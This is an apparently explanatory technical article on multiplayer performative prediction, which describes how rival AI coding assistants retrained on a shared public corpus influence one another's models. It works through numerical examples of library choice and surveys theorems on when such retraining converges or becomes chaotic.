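# Rival AI assistants retraining on a shared corpus: multiplayer performative prediction

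## How rival assistants come to train on one another's output

Multiplayer performative prediction is a branch of learning theory that studies groups of organisations whose predictive models change the data on which all of them later train. The standard examples are banks that judge the same loan applicants and navigation apps that route the same drivers. AI assistants for programming and writing also fit this description. These assistants are models that suggest code or text, which users can accept, edit or reject. Several vendors, the companies that train and deploy the assistants, serve overlapping groups of users. Those users publish part of what they accept in public repositories and documents, and the vendors draw on this shared corpus to train their next models.

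A vendor can end up training on a rival's output without any agreement, leak or deliberate copying. Researchers disagree about whether the models settle or swing back and forth after many rounds of this. Some expect rival models to become more alike, or to drift together away from what people write without AI help.

### From an accepted suggestion to a rival's next model

Suppose a programmer needs to fetch data from a web service, and two open-source libraries, A and B, would do the job equally well. The first vendor's assistant suggests a line that imports A. The programmer accepts it, runs the program, and commits the file to a public GitHub repository. The commit is under the programmer's name, and the file may not show that a model wrote the line. Some months later, a second vendor collects public code to train its next model, including this file, where the import of A counts as another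 example of what programmers do. The second vendor's new assistant then suggests A slightly more often to its own users, who also publish their code.

The existing evidence covers the steps of this process separately. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews companies' papers and technical reports on how they train large language models. Early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM trained on scraped collections such as GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the collections used by different companies overlapped substantially. In the three best-documented model families (Llama, GPT and Phi), developers reused some older data at each update and added newer material from the web. Vu and colleagues infer that future models will train on other companies' outputs as well as their own. This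 inference is hard to avoid if the web contains text from many assistants and every developer scrapes it.

Reports published after 2023 give few details about training data, but the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPTBot, a crawler that collects content the company may use for training. According to Anthropic (2026), the crawling for its model Claude Opus 5 ran from March 2024 to July 2026, and the sources included most forms of publicly available online data. ChatGPT was released in 2022, so the web being crawled already contained assistants' output.

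Outsiders cannot work out how far two vendors' collections overlap, because the vendors' public summaries of their training data leave out the necessary details. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) grades these summaries. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), most providers name Common Crawl but not the version they used, and none lists the specific websites it crawls. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and another 46 models for which the lab found none. AIAL gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

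The chain can also break if a user rejects or rewrites the suggestion, the file stays in a private repository, or the second vendor filters the file out. Each break reduces the amount of assistant-written material that a rival collects, but the structure of the feedback loop stays the same.

Most earlier research looked at a simpler loop, in which one model trains on its own past output. Vu and colleagues argue that this literature overlooked the fact that many vendors share the same web. The omission matters because a vendor could in principle compare a scraped file with records of its own assistant's output, but it has no such records for a rival's assistant.

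### When a model changes its own data

Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source that does not respond to the model. Economists questioned that kind of assumption long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that a published economic forecast changes the activity it forecasts and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

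Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. The feedback can be self-reinforcing, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be self-defeating, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it as a result. The import of library A is self-reinforcing, since each proposal that a user accepts and publishes adds to the evidence that programmers use A.

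The theory's central device is the distribution map D. It takes a model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives the probability distribution D(θ) of the data that the vendor will observe after deploying that model. D includes the combined effect of everything that happens between deployment and data collection (acceptance, editing, publication, scraping), but the theory does not specify any of these steps. In the basic version, D depends only on the current model, so the same model always leads to the same data distribution. Public repositories do not fit this assumption, because old code stays in them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) also treats the harder case in which the data depend on every model deployed so far.

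Sensitivity measures how strongly the data respond. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, the data do not depend on the model and the textbook assumption holds. If ε is large, a small change in the model can greatly change the data.

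Companies cope with moving data by retraining. The theory's idealised version, repeated retraining, fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for data z from D(θₖ).

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model predicts the data point z badly. A model θˢ is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. Such a model minimises the average loss on data from D(θˢ), the distribution it brings about.

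Performative optimality, a different property, requires a model to minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ), so θ determines both the predictions and the data they are tested on. To find such a model, a vendor has to compare models that would each produce different data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to do well on this measure. Learning means predicting the present data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If a vendor's assistant always proposed library A, the vendor might in time face a corpus in which nearly everyone used A, and its next model would predict that corpus very well whether or not A deserved such wide use.

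If retraining settles on a model, that model is stable, because each round of retraining takes the present data as given. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data a vendor sees there never contradict its model. Another model might still do better on the data that it would cause, but the vendor cannot tell without deploying it or knowing how the data would respond. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which a stable model has the highest loss of any model.

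### Several vendors and one body of data

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extended the theory to competitors. There are n players, and player i chooses a model xᵢ. The data that player i observes come from a distribution

Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ),

which depends on every player's model. A vendor that leaves its own assistant untouched can still find its data changed, because a rival has released something new. Player i wants a low average loss on these data. In most practical cases, Narang and colleagues note, a player's loss involves only its own model and its own data. The players then affect one another through the data alone, which is the situation of vendors that scrape the same repositories.

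Two kinds of equilibrium matter in this game. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's model is already the best fit to the data that the whole set of models produces. In symbols, x* = (x*₁, …, x*ₙ) is such an equilibrium if, for every player i,

x*ᵢ minimises the average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ, z) over xᵢ, for data z from Dᵢ(x*₁, …, x*ₙ).

The distribution stays fixed while the player considers alternatives. At a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept of game theory, no player can gain by deviating even when it counts the effect of its deviation on the data. For every player i,

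x*ᵢ minimises the average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ, z) over xᵢ, for data z from Dᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ),

where x*₋ᵢ stands for the models of all the other players. The only change is that xᵢ now appears inside the distribution too.

When player i adjusts its model slightly, its average loss changes for two reasons. The model fits the existing data better or worse, which changes the loss at a rate Pᵢ, and the data themselves shift, which changes it at a rate Qᵢ. Narang and colleagues show that, when there are no limits on which models a player may choose, Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0 for every player at a Nash equilibrium. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a performatively stable equilibrium requires only that Pᵢ = 0 for every player. Vendors that simply retrain on the data they collect ignore Qᵢ. If their models stop changing, they have reached a performatively stable equilibrium, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

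The navigation app example is the closest to a shared corpus among the cases that Narang and colleagues describe. Each app has a rule for recommending routes. Drivers follow the recommendations of several apps at once, and together they produce a single set of travel times that all the apps observe. The players therefore share one distribution, D₁ = D₂ = … = Dₙ. By contrast, in their university admissions example, applicants shape their files with several universities in mind, but each university receives its own pool of applications.

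Assistant vendors fall between these two cases. Public code is like the travel times, an outcome that everybody can see. But vendors also hold private data, which is training data that only one vendor has. OpenAI mentions data obtained through third-party partners, and Anthropic lists private datasets among the sources for its model Claude Fable 5. Unlike feedback in traffic, which tends to be self-defeating, an assistant's preference for a library tends to reinforce itself.

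### Two vendors and one library

The following small example uses invented numbers to calculate how the loop behaves.

Two vendors offer coding assistants. For a certain kind of task, vendor i's assistant uses library A at rate xᵢ, so that xᵢ = 0.9 means nine times in ten. Programmers working unaided use A at rate h. Of the relevant code in the shared corpus, a share s comes from assistants, and wⱼ is vendor j's share of the market. The rate of library A in the corpus is then

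m = (1 − s)h + s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Each vendor trains its next model on a blend. The corpus has weight a, and the vendor's private data, in which A occurs at rate pᵢ, have weight 1 − a. The next model's rate is

new xᵢ = (1 − a)pᵢ + am.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | human rate of using library A | 0.5 |
| s | assistant-written share of the corpus | 0.5 |
| w₁, w₂ | market shares | 0.5 each |
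| a | training weight on the corpus | 0.8 |
| p₁, p₂ | rates in private data | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| x₁, x₂ | rates of the first models | 0.9 and 0.7 |

The second formula assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next word or symbol, reproduces the data's conditional frequencies exactly if the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough. As in the example here, his account of language-model retraining treats the next model as a weighted average of human data and the previous model, but the example adds a rival and private data.

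Now run one round. The first models happen to match their vendors' private data, at 0.9 and 0.7, and average 0.8. The corpus rate is

m = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Vendor 1 retrains and gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.70. Vendor 2 gets 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.66. Retraining changed both models, so the starting pair was not a performatively stable equilibrium.

Vendor 2's training data consist of 20 per cent private data, 40 per cent human-written public code, 20 per cent earlier output from its own assistant and 20 per cent output from vendor 1's assistant. If vendor 1's first model had used library A at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.9, vendor 2's next model would have used it at 0.62 instead of 0.66, a difference of four percentage points, even though the two companies had exchanged nothing.

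In the same example, if vendor 1 alone raised its rate by 0.10, the corpus rate would rise by 0.025. When vendor 1 next collected data, it would treat that rise as a fact about programmers, although the rise would partly result from its own decision. At a Nash equilibrium, vendor 1 would have taken this effect into account. If both vendors raised their rates by 0.10, the corpus rate would rise by 0.05 and the rates of both next models by 0.04. The loop gain is the fraction of a common change that returns after one round. In this example it is 0.4, which equals a times s.

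Three assumptions simplify the arithmetic. Users accept A and B equally readily, so curation, their selection of what survives into the corpus, favours neither library. The human rate h stays fixed, although programmers who read assistant-written code all day may well pick up its habits. Finally, each round's corpus replaces the last one. If the corpus kept its old files, new output would be a smaller part of it and each round would shift the models less.

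### Whether, where and how far apart

People often conflate three questions about this loop, one of which is whether the process settles at all. It may not, even with a single player. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the original 2020 work in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. No stable model exists in this example, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

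If the models settle, they could do so close to the human rate of 0.5 or far above it, and no one could tell which from their stability alone.

One round cut the gap between the two vendors' models from 0.20 to 0.04. Both vendors add the same term, am, so subtracting one new rate from the other cancels it and leaves (1 − a)(p₁ − p₂) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the assistant-written code in the corpus. Without that code, the new rates would have been 0.58 and 0.54 instead of 0.70 and 0.66, still 0.04 apart. If the corpus rate swung up and down from round to round, the two models would swing with it and stay 0.04 apart. With a training weight of 0.2 on the corpus instead of 0.8, the gap would be 0.16, even if the process settled without swings.

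## The case that retraining settles at a stable point

The two vendors in the library example reach a stable point quickly. If both keep retraining on the corpus that their latest models produce, their rates of using library A develop like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Average | Distance of the average from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
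| 1 | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.613 | 0.013 |
| Limit | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0 |

Each distance in the last column is 0.4 of the one above it, and 0.4 is the loop gain. Averaging the two vendors' update formulas gives

new average = 0.36 + 0.4 × old average.

The 0.36 comes from data that the models do not affect. Private data contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and human-written public code contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. The equation leaves only one average unchanged, 0.36/0.6 = 0.60, which does not depend on the first models' rates. If both assistants had started by using A one time in ten, the average would have risen from 0.10 to 0.40 and then 0.52, still approaching 0.60.

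The first models' accidental preferences therefore fade, because each round passes on only a fraction of them, while the private and human-written data enter every round with the same weight. Keeping old files in the corpus slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit. If each round replaced only half of the corpus, 0.7 of the remaining distance would be left after a round instead of 0.4, and the average would still approach 0.60.

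### A theorem for any number of vendors

Narang and colleagues proved that retraining behaves this way in a wide class of games. Their condition combines three constants:

- α measures how sharply the players' average losses curve. In the usual case, where a player's loss involves only its own model, the slope of that loss must change by at least α for every unit that the model moves.
- βᵢ measures how strongly the data tilt player i's loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss at that point changes by at most βᵢ.
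- γᵢ is the sensitivity of player i's data to the whole set of models, so rivals' models count here as much as the player's own.

The product βᵢγᵢ limits how far player i's loss can tilt when the models move by one unit. Dividing by α converts this tilt into a distance, the furthest that player i's best-fitting model can move in response. The theorem adds up the squares of these responses and takes the root:

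ρ = √( Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² ).

If ρ is below 1, the game has exactly one performatively stable equilibrium x*, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. After each round,

‖xᵗ⁺¹ − x*‖ ≤ ρ · ‖xᵗ − x*‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. With ρ = 0.4, at most about one per cent of the initial distance remains after five rounds. With ρ = 0.9, which still satisfies the theorem, the same reduction can take 44 rounds, or 22 years for vendors that retrain twice a year.

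The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the vendors deploy the models x, and retraining turns these into y. In the other, they deploy x′, and retraining gives y′.

1. The data in the two histories differ by at most γᵢ‖x − x′‖ for player i. At any given model, the slope of player i's average loss therefore differs between the histories by at most βᵢγᵢ‖x − x′‖. For all players together, the difference is at most √(Σβᵢ²γᵢ²) · ‖x − x′‖.
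2. On the first history's data, the slopes at y are zero, because y is the best fit to those data. Since the losses curve by at least α, the slopes at y′ must have a combined size of at least α‖y − y′‖.
3. On the second history's data, the slopes at y′ are zero. By step 1 they can then be no larger than √(Σβᵢ²γᵢ²) · ‖x − x′‖ on the first history's data. Together with step 2, this gives ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖.
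4. Retraining therefore brings any two sets of models closer together by the factor ρ. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that such a map has exactly one fixed point and that repeated application leads to it.

These steps leave out the case where a player's best model lies on the boundary of the set it may choose from. The full proof uses inequalities to cover that case. Narang and colleagues also show that when each player's loss involves only its own model, every player can use its own curvature αᵢ in the formula, so a single player with a flat loss no longer sets α for all the others.

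### Why the number of vendors drops out

To apply the theorem to the library example, let z be 1 if a training example uses library A and 0 if it uses B, and give each vendor the loss ½(xᵢ − z)². The best fit is then the frequency of A in the vendor's training data, as with cross-entropy. Both α and βᵢ equal 1.

That leaves γᵢ. If the models' rates change, the frequency of A in each vendor's data changes by a times s times the market-weighted average of those changes. When n vendors have equal shares, this average is at most 1/√n times the length of the whole list of changes. So γᵢ = as/√n, and

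ρ = √( n · (as)²/n ) = as.

Moving from two vendors to ten that split the same output equally lowers γᵢ from about 0.28 to about 0.13 but leaves ρ at 0.4. New rivals that only divide the existing output therefore do not destabilise the feedback loop. Entrants could still strengthen it by persuading more programmers to use assistants. If that raised s from 0.5 to 0.75, ρ would rise to 0.6.

In this example, ρ could reach 1 only if the vendors had no private data and nobody wrote public code unaided. The example is favourable because users pass on an assistant's preference at most one for one. If any step in the loop amplifies preferences, ρ can exceed 1, and an equilibrium may then not exist.

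A loop can still be stable when ρ is above 1. Suppose one vendor has 91 per cent of the market and nine others have one per cent each. For unequal shares the formula becomes ρ = as · √(nΣwᵢ²), which here is 1.15, so the theorem does not guarantee stability. Yet the market-weighted average covers 60 per cent of the remaining distance in every round, as before. The theorem misses this because it measures distance as the length of the whole list of models. If distance is measured instead by the vendor furthest from its equilibrium rate, each round cuts it to at most 0.4 of its former value, whatever the market shares.

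Full retraining is an idealisation because it requires every vendor to find the exact best fit in every round. Narang and colleagues also study players that take a single gradient step, a small adjustment in the direction that lowers the loss, before the data respond again. For a step of size α/L², where L is the fastest rate at which the slopes of the loss can change, they prove convergence only if ρ is below 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29. The library example has a ρ of 0.4, which fails this stricter test, but it still settles because its prescribed step size is 1 and a single step lands exactly on the best fit.

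The result for noisy steps, which use a random sample of the data, holds for every ρ below 1 if the steps are small enough (under 0.075 in the example). The noise keeps the models fluctuating near the equilibrium. If ρ is below one half, the players can get as close to the equilibrium as they like by halving the step size in stages.

### Vendors that retrain at different times

The theorem assumes that all players retrain at the same time. Real vendors follow their own schedules, so a vendor that collects data in June may pick up text from a model that a rival released in May. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the convergence result to staggered retraining by two models. In each round, the models can retrain together, or one can go first and the other then trains on output from its updated rival. The order can change between rounds, so the proof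 covers nine combinations of two successive rounds.

Write r₁ and r₂ for the two models' responses, the ratios βᵢγᵢ/αᵢ. The convergence factor κ is the largest of three numbers:

r₁ + r₂, (2r₁ + r₂)/(1 − r₁), (r₁ + 2r₂)/(1 − r₂).

If κ is below 1, a stable point exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most κ, regardless of the order in which the models retrain. This condition is demanding, since two identical vendors meet it only if the response is below one quarter. In the library example the response is 0.28 and κ is about 1.18, so the theorem does not apply.

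The example nevertheless settles under any schedule. When a vendor retrains, its distance from equilibrium becomes at most 0.4 times the larger of the two vendors' previous distances. Once both have retrained, the larger distance is at most 0.4 times its old value. If vendor 1 always goes first, the loop converges slightly faster because vendor 2 trains on fresher data. In the long run, each full round then leaves about 0.31 of the distance.

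Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the result that replaces κ with a minimum share of human-written data. These data do not change with the models, so a larger share lowers the sensitivity. If the share is high enough in both models' training data in every round, there is a single stable point, and both the models and their training data converge to it. This version also requires that the data be bounded and that the models' outputs and the users' preferences vary smoothly.

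The guarantee requires a higher share of human-written data than the main text of the paper suggests. The main text sets the threshold at a constant τ between 0 and 1, but the proof in the appendix supports a threshold of 1 − τ. By the appendix's formula, τ is always below one quarter, so the guarantee requires more than 75 per cent human-written data even in the best case. In the library example, the share is 60 per cent if the private data count as human-written, yet the loop still settles.

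A smaller share was also enough in the paper's experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half generated. Simulated users with opposite tastes in colour had selected the generated ones. In the run the paper plots, one model received another 2,000 selected images per round. The changes in both models' parameters fell below the chosen cut-off of 10⁻⁴, the models' scores levelled off, and the researchers took round 54 as the stable point. Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment is some evidence that models can settle without them. But it involved only two small models, both anchored by the same fixed stock of real images. The paper's main results concern how curation affects where the models settle,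 and they matter more for shared bias than for convergence.

### Vendors as a network

Real vendors also differ in how much assistant-written text they collect and which assistants wrote it. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent the models as points in a network, with arrows showing how generated data flows between them. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's generated training data that comes from model j, so each row of the table W adds up to 1. λᵢ is the weight of generated data relative to human-written data in model i's training, so if λᵢ is 1, each kind makes up half.

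Every model has an amplification factor, which limits how strongly its next version responds to a small change in the models that supply it:

bᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)).

Mᵢ is the largest effect that a small change in any one supplier can have on the slope of model i's loss. The curvature αᵢ has the same role as before, but Wei and colleagues measure it on human-written data and only near the fixed point. The term Lᵢεᵢ accounts for differences between generated and human-written data. εᵢ is the distance between model i's human-written data and its most distant supplier's output, and Lᵢ converts that distance into a possible loss of curvature. In the library example, λᵢ is 2/3, Mᵢ and αᵢ are 1 and Lᵢ is 0, so bᵢ is 0.4, which is the share of each vendor's training data that comes from assistants.

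Multiplying each row of W by the corresponding model's amplification factor gives a comparison matrix, diag(b)W. Its spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix eventually stretches or shrinks a disturbance. If this radius is below 1 and αᵢ exceeds Lᵢεᵢ for every model, then models that start close enough to a fixed point converge to it, and in the long run each round multiplies their distance from it by at most the radius. Wei and colleagues prove this by approximating retraining near the fixed point with a linear map and showing that model j's effect on the next version of model i is at most bᵢwᵢⱼ. The actual effects therefore cannot build up faster than these limits do.

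For a single model that trains on its own output, the stability condition reduces to λ < α/(2Lε). A model that reproduces its human-written data more closely has a smaller ε, so it can train on more of its own output and still meet the condition.

The network form also shows which routes carry the feedback. Suppose vendor 1's output reaches vendor 2, vendor 2's output reaches vendor 3, and vendor 3's output returns to vendor 1. The gain of this cycle is the geometric mean of its three products bᵢwᵢⱼ. The spectral radius is at least as large as the largest cycle gain, so one strong cycle can make the guarantee fail for the whole network, however weak the other links are. A long cycle has the same gain as a short one if every step in both has the same product. Low cycle gains do not ensure stability, because many weak cycles can overlap and raise the spectral radius. In the library example,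 every cycle has a gain of 0.2, but the spectral radius is 0.4.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on four image generators. Two were diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, and two were flow-matching models, which learn a continuous path from noise to images. All four had access to the full CIFAR-10 collection. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained further on a mixture of 10,000 real and generated images. They compared four arrangements: each model using only its own output, a ring with weak links between models, a ring with strong links, and a densely connected network. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), which compares generated with real images using features that an image-recognition network extracts.

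Quality fell in all four arrangements as the share of generated images rose. The two rings had the same links but different trends, so the pattern of links alone could not explain the results. The isolated models and the weak ring also had different trends, although the overall size of W (its norm) was the same for both. With real images in the mixture, the densely connected models deteriorated less than those in the strong ring.

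These results fit a criterion that combines amplification with the pattern of links, but they test it only weakly. The authors did not estimate the amplification factors of the four networks. The image scores also cannot show whether a system is drifting or settling at a lower quality. Because the runs took so much compute, the authors varied the random seed between rounds instead of averaging over three complete runs, as they did in their smaller experiments.

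### One corpus for all

Vendors that scrape the same repositories form a special kind of network, for which the spectral radius has a simple formula. All of them collect the same mixture of assistants' output, so every row of W is the same list of market shares, w₁ to wₙ. If a disturbance changes the models by v₁ to vₙ, the comparison matrix turns the change in model i into

bᵢ × (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ).

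The bracket is the same for every vendor. After one round the changes are therefore in proportion to the amplification factors, and each further round multiplies them all by

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ.

This sum is the spectral radius, which equals the average of the vendors' amplification factors weighted by market share. For the market with one dominant vendor and nine small ones, it gives the actual loop gain, 0.4, whereas the earlier formula gave 1.15.

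Steady vendors can therefore offset an unsteady one. Suppose one vendor has an amplification factor of 1.5 and 20 per cent of the market, and every other vendor has a factor of 0.5. The average is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the theorem guarantees local stability. If the unsteady vendor trained only on its own output, the radius would be 1.5 and there would be no guarantee. Its market share also matters, because at 60 per cent it would raise the average to 1.1.

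Wei and colleagues checked a case like this in a linear system whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. Three of the four models had a sensitivity of 1 and the fourth had 1.8. Generated data made up half of the training mixture. When each model used only its own generated data, the slowest-converging part of the system kept 0.900 of its distance from equilibrium after each round. When all four drew equally on a common pool, it kept 0.600. The isolated system would become unstable once generated data made up more than 56 per cent of the mixture, and the pooled system only above 83 per cent.

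Their general theorem does not capture this improvement. A model's amplification factor depends on its worst supplier, and in a common pool the fourth model supplies everyone. All four factors therefore rise to 0.9, and the guarantee for the pooled system ends at 56 per cent, the same as for the isolated one. The weighted average is reliable only if the factors in it are accurate, and those can change when a vendor joins the corpus.

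An unsteady model can also worsen the output of the others. In another experiment, on artificial two-dimensional data, one of the four models was a generative adversarial network, a type that is trained to fool a second network and is often hard to train. When this model took part in the strongest cycles, the output of all four drifted further from the real data than in a similar group of connected models that involved it less.

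### Large models and the assumptions of the proofs

All of these proofs need a positive α, which the loss of a large neural network does not have. Strong convexity means that the loss has a single minimum and rises steeply enough in every direction away from it. But swapping two internal units of a network, together with their connections, changes the parameters without changing any output, so the best-fitting model is almost never unique. Large networks also have flat directions, in which the parameters can move without affecting the fit, and along these α is zero. This breaks the third step of the proof, which uses α to show that a slight tilt of the loss moves the model only a short way. Where the loss is flat, a slight tilt can move the minimum a long way.

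This objection has a partial answer. A parameter change that leaves every output the same also leaves the corpus the same, so it cannot feed back into training. The library example relies on this when it describes each assistant only by its rate of using A, not by its parameters. The answer is incomplete because a parameter change may leave the loss on the training data the same but still alter how the assistant responds to unusual requests, and users publish some of those responses too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify for modern networks. They point to work on single models that places conditions on predictions instead of parameters, but they think extending such results to strongly coupled models is still difficult.

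Wei and colleagues assume curvature only near the fixed point. They also assume that a vendor choosing among equally good models picks the one closest to its last, which is roughly what happens when it continues training an existing model. The resulting theorem is weaker because it does not specify how close to the fixed point the models must start, and it presumes that a fixed point exists. They prove existence in general only for models that have the same human-written data and learn the same distribution from it, which excludes vendors with different private data. A vendor that builds its next assistant on a new architecture also changes the retraining map, and the new map may have a different fixed point or none.

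A different difficulty is that nobody knows the distribution map for public code, so nobody can look up its sensitivity. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace βᵢ and γᵢ with a single quantity that players can measure. Each player takes its present model, calculates the slope of its average loss on the old data and on the new data, and divides the difference by the distance that all the models have moved. The largest such ratio along the path of retraining is the measured sensitivity ε̂ᵢ. Retraining converges if

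α > √( Σᵢ ε̂ᵢ² ),

and with finite samples the authors require α to be more than twice the right-hand side. The distribution map can have any form as long as this ratio stays bounded. The method also avoids estimating Wasserstein distances, which takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

This removes one obstacle for assistant vendors, but two remain. The result still assumes strong curvature, and to calculate the ratio, a vendor must know how far its rivals' models have moved, which it cannot observe if they keep their parameters secret.

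Zhong and colleagues also propose an algorithm to force convergence. It adds a penalty of (g/2)‖xᵢ‖² to each player's loss and increases g until the curvature is large enough. They tested it on a prediction game between two platforms, a model of 28 oil-exporting countries and a pricing game between Uber and Lyft in Boston. It converged within five rounds in the first game and within ten in the others. All three games used small models and distribution maps that the authors specified themselves.

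A drawback of the penalty is that it changes the point at which the players settle. The library example does not need a penalty, because its curvature of 1 already exceeds twice 0.4. If the vendors added one anyway, with g = 0.5, the loop gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 and the models would settle sooner. But their average rate of using library A would be 0.33 instead of 0.60, well below the rate in both the human-written code and the private data.

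## The case that retraining oscillates

Retraining can fail to settle if the data respond strongly enough to the models. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved this for learners that all predict the same outcome. The models converge if the learners adjust them in small enough steps. But for any fixed step size, the models behave chaotically if the learners' combined influence on the data is large enough.

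### Learners that move a shared outcome

In this model, every data point has a list of features x and an outcome y. Learner i predicts y with a weighted sum of the features, and its weights θⁱ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Once n learners have deployed their models, the outcome is

y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ) · x + noise.

The weights θ⁰ would determine the outcome if nobody predicted it. The positive number λᵢ is learner i's influence, and L is the sum of all the influences. Piliouras and Yu suggest that for hedge funds forecasting a price, λᵢ could stand for a fund's capital.

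The learners use a method called exponentiated gradient descent. For each weight θₖ, a learner calculates gₖ, the rate at which its average loss on the present data would rise if θₖ grew. It then replaces θₖ with

θₖ · exp(−η gₖ)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets how far the model moves in one round. As in ordinary retraining, the learner takes the data as given and ignores its own effect on them.

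If no feature duplicates the others, the game has exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, which gives the models their lowest total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that the models converge to it if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, apart from some special cases that the theorem excludes. They also prove that, with two features and a shared learning rate, the models become chaotic once L passes a limit they call the carrying capacity, however small the learning rate is.

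"Chaotic" here has the meaning Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke gave it in 1975. It requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them forever alternate between coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. So someone who knows the starting models only approximately cannot predict where they will be many rounds later.

### From damped swings to chaos

In the paper's simulation, two independent features have variances of 3 and 7, and θ⁰ is zero. All learners start with the same model, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. One round changes it to

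new p = p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L).

The stable point is 0.7 because 3 × 0.7 equals 7 × 0.3, so shifting a little weight from one feature to the other does not reduce the loss. Near this point, each round multiplies a small deviation by

1 − 0.7 × 0.3 × u = 1 − 0.21u.

The deviation shrinks as long as this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires u to be below 9.52. Piliouras and Yu's chaotic run has η = 0.05, so u is simply 1 + L and stability ends at L = 8.52. Their run has L = 14, well beyond that limit. The formula gives these weights for several levels of influence, all with η = 0.05 and the paper's starting weight of 0.2:

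| Round | L = 2 | L = 7 | L = 10 | L = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.838 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.749 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.781 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.594 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.824 | 0.991 |
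| Long run | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 and 0.90 in turn | irregular swings |

With L = 2 the weight climbs steadily to 0.7. With L = 7 it overshoots by less each round. With L = 10 the swings grow until the weight alternates between about 0.50 and 0.90. With L = 14 each small deviation from 0.7 moves to the other side and more than doubles. Piliouras and Yu find that the loss then fluctuates chaotically too, and that the chaos persists when the learners estimate their gradients from small samples.

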